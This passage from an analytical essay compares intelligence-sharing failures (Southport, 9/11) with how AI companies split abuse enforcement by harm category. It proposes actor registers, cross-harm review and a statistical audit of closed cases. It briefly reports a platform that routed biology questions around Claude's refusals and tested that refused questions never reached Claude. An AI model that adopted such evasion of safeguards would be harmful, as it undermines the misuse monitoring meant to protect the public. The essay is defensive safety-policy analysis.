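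Prevent officers may also have misunderstood a label. An intelligence unit had marked the referrals as having no "CT/DE relevance", short for counterterrorism or domestic extremism. The unit used the phrase to decide whether an item belonged in an intelligence database, but the officers seem to have taken it as a judgement that the boy posed no terrorist risk. The same could happen at an AI company if a classifier's "no violence" label meant only that a message had scored below the threshold for blocking, but a reviewer took it to mean that the user was harmless.

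The Home Office reviewer concluded that the emphasis on ideology had "created a gap". But the rules already allowed officers to go further. A June 2019 letter to Prevent staff had described people who were obsessed with mass violence but had no clear ideology, and the reviewer thought the first referral contained enough to send the boy to Channel. As with the wall, staff understood the category more narrowly than the written rules defined it. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Adrian Fulford, reached a similar view. Newswav's *Southport killer’s parents ‘bear considerable blame’ for ‘preventable’ attack, damning report finds* quotes him as calling uncertainty about ideology "a significant factor" but saying that rejecting the first referral was "simply the wrong decision".

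Fulford could question witnesses, which the earlier reviewer could not. The Southport Inquiry (2026) found a wider problem. No agency took responsibility for the danger the boy posed to other people. Prevent dealt with terrorism, child protection mainly with harm to the child, and the council's family support service with problems at home. The risk that he would hurt someone else "fell between their respective remits". Agencies kept passing the case on and closing their own files. The police, for example, repeatedly considered their part finished once they had referred the case to the council's safeguarding hub.

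In March 2022 officers found him on a bus with a knife, and he told them he had wanted to stab someone. The two probationary constables who dealt with the incident knew very little of his history. Fulford concluded that if the agencies had properly understood that history, they would have arrested him and probably searched his home. They could then have found the seeds he had bought to make ricin, a poison.

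Boundaries between agencies were only part of the failure. Officials often excused the boy's violence as a result of his autism, and hardly anyone looked closely at what he did online. His parents learned in the week before the attack that he was gathering weapons and still wanted to attack someone, but they told no one in authority. Fulford thinks the attack would not have happened if they had reported what they knew, and that adequate arrangements from 2019 onwards would very probably have prevented it. According to Hansard (2025), Lord Anderson, who examined Prevent's decisions, found that some were wrong, but that whether different ones would have saved the victims "will never be known". Fulford's more confident conclusion depends on several agencies acting well over nearly five years, while Anderson was considering only Prevent.

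*Prevent Learning Review*, by the campaign group Prevent Watch, disputes the claim that the boy escaped the attention of counterterrorism police because he never reached Channel. It says the police had already assessed him and judged him unsuitable for it. That is a fair point about who saw the case, but it doesn't make the police's judgement any better.

### The trouble with a wider gate

The government has since clarified, in guidance published in February, that a clear ideology "is not mandatory" for a referral to Prevent, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026). In July it accepted all the inquiry's recommendations for central government and announced a taskforce on extreme violence without an ideology, according to the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026). The inquiry's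 second phase, due to report in spring 2027, will consider how to manage people who are fixated on violence.

Broader referral criteria will bring in many people who would never hurt anyone. The Children's Commissioner for England found that Prevent received more than 4,700 referrals of children last year, and that almost three quarters of child referrals in 2024-25, perhaps 3,400 a year, involved no clear ideology. Many of these children were fascinated by extreme violence, but very few will go on to kill. The Home Office reviewer, who wanted the gap closed, also warned against expanding Prevent to take in everyone with complex needs.

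Although poor information sharing had done so much harm in the case, Fulford put clear responsibility ahead of combining the agencies' data. He wanted one agency to be responsible for each dangerous young person, and a risk assessment that all the agencies could use. A psychiatrist had suggested a "unified system" in which every agency could see the others' files, but Fulford thought this was probably unachievable for reasons of both principle and practicality.

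### Whether the warnings were clear at the time

The classic objection to studies like these is that useful clues are easy to pick out once a disaster has happened. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, made it in *Pearl Harbor* (1962), where she called the useful clues signals and the rest noise. American officials had decoded many Japanese messages before the attack in 1941, and in retrospect some of them plainly point to Hawaii. For instance, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were moored. But Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and officials had plenty of evidence that Japan would attack somewhere else.

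Important warnings were also hard to pick out in the summer of 2001. President Bush's daily briefings contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin between his inauguration and 10 September, and most of the threats that summer seemed to concern targets abroad. Officials expected an attack around 4 July, but none came. The FBI's head of counterterrorism told the 9/11 Commission he wished he had had 500 analysts studying threats from Bin Ladin instead of two. Counts of the missed opportunities also differ. Zegart found 23, while Reason's *Could the CIA and FBI Have Stopped 9/11?* says the Commission focused on 10 occasions when the agencies should have shared information about Mihdhar and Hazmi.

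Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable and that their causes are "political and psychological more often than organizational". Leaders often receive a warning and don't believe it. Reorganising an agency can therefore bring only modest improvements, and each reform has drawbacks. A more sensitive warning system, for example, produces more false alarms, and people begin to ignore the alarms.

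Betts's argument fits Challenger and Moussaoui well, because in both cases people heard the warning and rejected it. It fits Mihdhar less well, because the FBI's investigators never heard what Dave knew.

Hindsight also can't account for what people wrote or did before anyone knew the outcome. Mary understood the importance of the Los Angeles cable as soon as she read it, three weeks before the attacks. The Cole investigator asked to join the search and was refused. In December 2019 the Southport attacker's school warned a police officer that he might "fall through the cracks" between two local authorities and that there could be a serious incident. Such records can still mislead, because inquiries rarely look for equally alarmed emails about people who turned out to be harmless. But a request that an organisational boundary blocked at the time is much better evidence of a blind spot than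 clues an investigator pieced together afterwards. At an AI company, that evidence would be a record of an analyst asking another team about an account and getting no answer, or wanting to keep investigating and being told it wasn't their area.

### How far AI companies resemble intelligence agencies

An AI company should find it much easier to share information than the CIA and FBI did. It holds all the conversations on its service, except those it has deleted or agreed not to keep, and it has software that can read every one. The FBI had two analysts. The company's fraud and cyber teams work for the same executives, who can change an access rule without asking Congress. Privacy law still limits how the company can combine records, but it created most of the obstacles between its teams itself.

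But Abdulmutallab's case suggests that holding all the records may not help much, and the Southport case shows that people can read a colleague's conclusion and misunderstand it. An AI company that divides its work by harm is exposed to both problems. If several teams have each noticed something about an account, each may assume that another is dealing with it.

An AI company that becomes suspicious of a user has far weaker powers than the FBI or the police. The FBI could have detained Mihdhar, and the police could have searched the Southport attacker's home. The company can read what the user has typed, close the account and refer the case to the police, but it can't follow the user or question the user's parents. Combining its records may therefore strengthen a suspicion that it still can't confirm.

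An AI company also knows less about each person. Teachers in the Southport case had watched the boy for months and knew that he had taken a knife to school. An AI company may not know a user's real name or age, and it can't easily tell whether someone who describes an attack is planning one or writing a thriller. In most of the intelligence cases, officials already had a named suspect and a reason to worry. The company usually starts with hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them harmless, and no warning from a relative. It could easily produce more noise than the fusion centres did.

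In 2001, the CIA and FBI were in some ways more like two rival AI companies than two teams within one. Rival companies keep separate records and have legal and commercial reasons not to share them, and neither company can change this by reorganising its own staff.

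## Ways to connect the categories, and how to test them

An AI company can at least connect its own harm categories without abolishing them. The table compares five ways to do this. "Partial action" means the company acts on one harm without examining the rest of the account.

| Design | Blind spots it could reduce | Main cost | Who uses something like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels per case | Partial action, if someone reads the rest of the account | Reviewers' time | Anthropic, in some bans |
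| Shared register of actors | Partial action; weak signals from known actors | Wrong links between people | Anthropic |
| Investigators who work across harms | All three forms, in the few cases they take | Scarce staff | Meta |
| One severity scale | Partial action, if serious cases get a fuller review | False precision | Anthropic, in a looser form |
| Rule against serious unlisted harm | Conduct that fits no category | Vague rules | Anthropic, through its ban on breaking the law |

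Of these, only investigators who work across harms are likely to find a new actor who stays below every threshold, and they can look for only a few such actors. To catch more, a company has to combine its detectors' scores.

### Labels and a register of actors

The easiest change is to let analysts put several labels on a case. Anthropic already cites more than one rule in some bans. For example, it banned the 16 accounts in GTG-34007 (the linked Iranian units) for surveillance, misinformation and using Claude from a country where it isn't available. A company that labelled every case this way could count how often different harms occur together and use that to decide which detectors to combine.

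But analysts can label only what they have read. If a fraud analyst never opens the romance scammer's other conversations, the case gets one label even if the form allows several. The form should therefore have separate boxes for "checked, nothing found" and "not checked", so that nobody assumes a blank means the account is clean.

A shared register lets one team find out what another knows about the same actor. The closest public example is Anthropic's GTG (Generative Threat Group) numbers, which the company describes as its internal designators for actors it has seen abusing AI. Its September 2026 report uses them in six of its seven harm areas. The biology cases have no numbers, and Anthropic also withheld the countries and institutions involved.

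The numbers seem to sort actors by harm, though. Anthropic doesn't explain its numbering, but in the published cases the second digit is always 7 for weapons, 6 for distillation, 4 for influence operations and 0 for cyber operations. The one fraud case has a 5. The surveillance cases are split, with six 4s and four 0s. The digit may show which team opened the case or what kind of misuse that team noticed first. If so, GTG-30005, the Iran-linked actor who wrote handbooks for targeting US warships, was first registered under cyber operations rather than weapons. That would be a problem if each team looks only at its own entries, but not if every team can search the whole register and add to any entry.

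A register can also link unrelated actors. Some of the fraudulent accounts that Alibaba used to distil Claude also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because all three bought access through the same proxy services. In one biology case, an apparent single user was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had Claude draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes smallpox, in about an hour. If Anthropic had recorded the account as one actor, it would have attributed that work to all the others.

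A company can reduce this risk by keeping separate entries for actors and for the infrastructure they use, and by noting how sure it is of each link. The infrastructure entries may be more useful, because resellers or proxy services appear in Anthropic's cyber, fraud, biology and distillation cases, and an entry for one proxy network could connect cases that have no actor in common. The company could limit the privacy objections to combined records by restricting the register to confirmed violators.

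### Investigators who work across harms

Meta has described the broadest range of work. Nimmo and Hutchins based their kill chain on the threats that Meta's threat intelligence teams regularly dealt with: cyber espionage, influence operations, human exploitation, terrorism and organised crime, scams, and coordinated harassment. They favoured sharing records because a detail of little interest to one team may be what another needs to solve its case. But they wrote of "teams" in the plural, so Meta may still have divided the work by harm.

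OpenAI and Google describe narrower approaches. OpenAI's child safety investigators help with other high-risk cases that involve children. Google's threat analysts combine two sources of evidence, but both may concern the same kind of harm.

In 2025 the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) brought together investigators from its member companies, and one session covered hybrid harms. Gilmour (2026), in *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts*, reports that they concluded that violent extremists increasingly also abuse children or commit other crimes, and that safety teams need to coordinate across harms. The investigators see such cases every day, but Gilmour gives no figures for how many there are or how many were missed because teams did not coordinate.

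People who know several fields well are hard to hire. A company could get some of the benefit without hiring them by having one specialist from each category meet every week to read the same few difficult accounts. The specialists would learn what their colleagues look for, and each could notice things the others would miss.

### A common scale and a catch-all rule

*Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a way to compare different harms across five dimensions: physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. For each one, staff consider how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and who they are, how long it would last, what would cause it, how much the technology would contribute, and whether the company could reduce it. Anthropic has since named this the Unified Harm Framework and calls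 it a "structured lens" rather than a formal grading system.

The company uses the framework mainly to write policy and assess new features. While preparing to let Claude operate a computer, it considered financial fraud, phishing and influence operations together. This led it to set stricter enforcement thresholds for the feature and begin monitoring it with hierarchical summarisation.

Reviewers could use the same five dimensions as a checklist. A fraud analyst who had to consider physical and psychological harm as well as money would have a reason to look for the romance scammer's other victims. Combining the dimensions into a single score would bring back the problem of weighing one kind of harm against another. The company could use the score only to decide which cases to read first, so that a wrong score would delay a review but wouldn't close anyone's account.

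Anthropic grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far the material spreads. The Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a radio station broadcast its content every day. Anthropic didn't grade the fake accounts in GTG-54009 because it filed them under surveillance. The grade would probably have been low, since Anthropic caught that operation at the pilot stage.

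A catch-all rule is the only design aimed mainly at conduct that fits no category, such as the restaurant owner's fake bookings. It might forbid users from causing serious harm to others even when no other rule applies. To keep reviewers from using it to ban anyone they dislike, the company could require a second reviewer and a written explanation.

The history of GIFCT's database shows why companies need such a rule even if they organise enforcement around actors. The database holds hashes, or digital fingerprints, of terrorist material so that members can recognise copies. According to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026), it originally accepted only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list covering al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In March 2019 a gunman who belonged to neither group livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.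 GIFCT created a separate label for the footage and that year began to accept material from other attackers who film their violence. It later added manifestos and branded propaganda. GIFCT thus used categories based on behaviour to fill a gap left by a list of actors.

Catch-alls can also fill up quickly. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced its system for responding to attacks with three new types of alert. One of them, the Incident Advisory, is a flexible type for events that have very unclear information or no obvious end. GIFCT used it for six of the eight incidents it classified under the new system that year. An AI company should count what falls under its own catch-all, and when one kind of harm keeps appearing there, create a rule and a detector for that harm.

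### Sharing programmes divided by harm

Companies also share warnings with one another, but much of this happens through programmes that each cover one kind of harm. GIFCT covers terrorism and violent extremism. Lantern, run by the Tech Coalition, an industry group, covers online child sexual exploitation. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, focuses on severe risks from the most advanced models, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. None of the three is designed to share warnings about ordinary romance scams.

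GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Anthropic, TikTok, Roblox and four others had joined that year, and X, a founding member, had left. Its database then contained about 2.4 million hashes, representing some 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents. GIFCT doesn't list Anthropic among the members that use the database or are preparing to. The hashes would have limited value for a chatbot anyway, because they can identify an uploaded copy of a known propaganda video but not new propaganda that a model has written. They also contain no information about users, so a company that finds a match doesn't learn who posted the same video elsewhere.

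Lantern is closer to a shared register of actors, because members can exchange signals about accounts and behaviour as well as files. A signal might be an account that has been grooming children, a code word or the wording of a blackmail demand. Thirty-five companies take part, including OpenAI, according to the Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing*. From 2023 to 2025 they shared 2,047,982 signals and took 353,806 enforcement actions, including some against 164,575 accounts.

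More sharing has not brought a matching increase in enforcement. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* says members shared nearly a million signals that year, and its figures for accounts, web addresses and content add up to 76,928 actions, or about 8 for every 100 signals. Subtracting the 2025 figures from the cumulative totals gives about 26 per 100 for 2023 and 2024. Companies may have shared more duplicates in 2025, or may still be investigating that year's signals. But the figures, like the experience of the more expensive fusion centres, are a reason to measure the usefulness of shared information as well as its volume.

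Lantern partly connects two fields by sending its signals to payment companies such as PayPal and Western Union, which helps them find people who blackmail children for money or sell abuse images. But these companies can't send signals back. If one were the first to notice the romance scammer's demands to a child, it couldn't use Lantern to warn the AI company.

A member of 764 could appear in both systems without anyone realising it. One company might report the person's account to Lantern for coercing a child, and another might add a violent video by the same person to GIFCT's database. Because GIFCT's hashes don't identify users, nobody could match the two entries by name or account.

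So far, joint work has mostly spread knowledge among staff. GIFCT held the webinar with the Tech Coalition, and its investigators' group received briefings on the overlap between extremism and child abuse. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) also mentions an event with a United Nations counterterrorism body about extremists who target children. These efforts could help a terrorism analyst recognise the signs of child exploitation, but they don't connect the records. GIFCT planned a group for 2026 on other ways to share signals, including web links and how users move between platforms, and has written a new confidentiality agreement to allow wider sharing.

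Sharing also spreads mistakes. BSR, a consultancy that studied Lantern's effects on human rights, points out that if several companies close a person's accounts because of one unsubstantiated signal, that person has to appeal to each company separately. Connecting programmes for different harms would make this worse, since a weak suspicion of fraud could influence a child safety investigation of the same person. Neither GIFCT nor Lantern requires members to act automatically on what they receive, which is an important protection. Still, by the end of 2025 members had given feedback on only about 2 percent of GIFCT's hashes, although most of that feedback agreed with the labels. BSR recommended that Lantern check the quality of its signals and look into outside audits.

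### Direct tips about actors

Companies can also tell each other about an actor. OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offending on its platform, and Anthropic began looking for coordinated fake accounts in Kenya. It found a user, now labeled GTG-54004, who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them sound like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed the opposition coalition was collapsing before the 2027 election. Anthropic removed the account and built a detector for the pattern.

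The tip didn't depend on a programme for a particular harm or on a matching file. Two of Anthropic's nine influence cases began with outside tips, so such tips seem to matter in this field. The other tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, and exposed the operation in the Central African Republic. But the Kenyan tip was about influence operations for both companies, so one specialist may just have contacted another. It doesn't show that a warning from OpenAI's fraud investigators would reach Anthropic's child safety team. The stakes were also low, because Anthropic found that the posts hadn't reached any real people.

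Tips matter more when an actor divides the work between companies. The studio in the dating-app case used Claude for the fake people's conversations, another company's model to suggest replies for the real people it had hired, and an image model for profile pictures. No single AI company could see the whole scheme in its own records, however well its teams cooperated. Anthropic told the other AI companies what it had found and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps evaded their reviews.

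The platform in the chikungunya case began sending biology questions to more permissive models, and its developer wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would refuse still reached Claude. As a result, Anthropic would see fewer of the most worrying requests, and the company that received them might know nothing about the platform's history. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected companies and with governments, but the developer was back on Claude within days of the ban.

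### An audit of closed cases

Threat reports describe only the harms that companies noticed, but a company could look for the others in its own closed cases.

A company could draw 400 accounts at random from those it banned in the past few months and give each to a reviewer from a different category. For example, a child safety analyst might get a fraud case. The reviewer would read everything the company had about the account on the day of the ban and look for violations that the file doesn't mention. The company should decide in advance what counts as a finding. A sensible standard is a violation that the reviewer's own team would have acted on if it had found nothing else. A colleague should confirm each finding without knowing who made it.

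Suppose the reviewers find that 40 of the 400 accounts, or 10 percent, have an unrecorded violation in a second category. The standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, and 1.96 times that is about 0.03, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 13 percent. If the company bans 50,000 accounts a year, it probably fails to record such a violation in 3,500 to 6,500 of them.

The company should also count the second violations that its files already record. If another 60 accounts have them, 100 of the 400 belong to hybrid actors, and the company missed the second harm in 40 of those, or 40 percent. If another 360 have them, all 400 belong to hybrid actors, and the same 40 misses are only 10 percent. A company with the first result has a serious problem with hybrid actors, while one with the second has many of them but handles them fairly well.

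Some of the 40 violations may be minor, such as a phisher who also posted spam. If only eight would have led to a referral or a warning to a victim, the rate of serious misses is 2 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 4 percent. Even that rate might justify the cost if one of the eight involves a child in danger. The estimate is probably low, because a child safety analyst who reads a fraud case may overlook signs of a chemical weapon. Specialists from every category would have to read every account to catch everything.

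Reviewers tend to find something new when they recheck any file, so the audit needs a comparison group. The company could draw another 400 banned accounts and give them to fresh reviewers from the original category, with the same time and access. If these reviewers find 12 second-category violations, or 3 percent, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 10. That would mean reviewers from other categories notice violations that the original specialists tend to miss. If the fresh reviewers find 32, or 8 percent, the difference is only 2 points and could easily be chance. The company could then fix most of the problem by giving its existing specialists more time.

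For each miss, the company should also find out what went wrong:

- If the first analyst never opened the conversation, the company needs a rule that analysts keep reading after they confirm a violation.
- If the analyst read it but didn't recognise the harm, training or a cross-harm investigator would help.
- If the analyst recognised it but had nowhere to write it down, several labels per case would be enough.
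- If the analyst passed it on and nobody acted, someone has to be responsible for such cases.

### Accounts just below the thresholds

Every account in the first sample belongs to someone the company caught for at least one harm. The sample can therefore measure partial action, but it can't include the person who asked about a politician's route, a staff pass and a crowd barrier, because that person never scored high enough for review.

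The audit therefore also needs to sample accounts that scored just below the threshold on at least one detector and above it on none. The company could pick 2,000 that came close on one detector and 2,000 that came close on two or more, and mix them so that reviewers don't know which group an account is from. Both groups need to be larger than the sample of bans because most of these users will be harmless.

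Suppose reviewers find 10 misusers in the group that came close on one detector and 30 in the group that came close on several. The rates are 0.5 percent and 1.5 percent, a difference of 1 percentage point, with an interval of about 0.4 to 1.6 points. In another 1,000 reviews, the company could expect to find about 5 misusers by lowering its separate thresholds slightly, or about 15 by reviewing accounts that came close on several detectors. It should check that the 30 crossed harm categories, since a single phishing scheme might come close on both the fraud and cyber detectors. It could then begin to estimate whether hybrids are common enough to exceed the break-even shares for combining detectors.

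| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Reviewers from other categories find many serious violations in banned accounts, and fresh reviewers from the same category find few | Reviewing confirmed violators' accounts across harms |
| Both kinds of reviewer find many | Longer reviews by the existing specialists |
| Neither finds many | Keeping the present division for banned accounts |
| Accounts close to several thresholds contain clearly more misuse than accounts close to one | Combining detectors' scores |
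| Both groups contain about the same amount | Keeping detectors separate, and lowering thresholds if the amount is large |

The company should choose its figures for "many" and "clearly more" before the audit starts, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. The two samples may also support different positions. For example, a company could learn that its analysts stop reading too soon after a ban and that combining scores would add almost nothing.

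If reviewers found no hybrid actors among the 2,000 sampled accounts close to several thresholds, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, or 300 people if the service has 200,000 such accounts. The audit also reveals little about actors who score low on everything. If 100 of every million accounts belong to misusers, a random sample of 10,000 would contain one on average. Harms that fit no category may not set off any detector, so the company would have to look for them through complaints, news reports and tips.

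The audit itself intrudes on privacy. In the example, strangers would read the conversations of 3,960 people who had done nothing wrong. The company could hide names, restrict who takes part and delete the reviewers' notes afterwards. It would also have to finish the audit before it deleted the records.

At two hours for each of the 800 banned accounts and 15 minutes for each of the 4,000 others, the audit would take 2,600 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. A large company could staff that. It could also publish the resulting percentages without identifying any user or revealing its thresholds.
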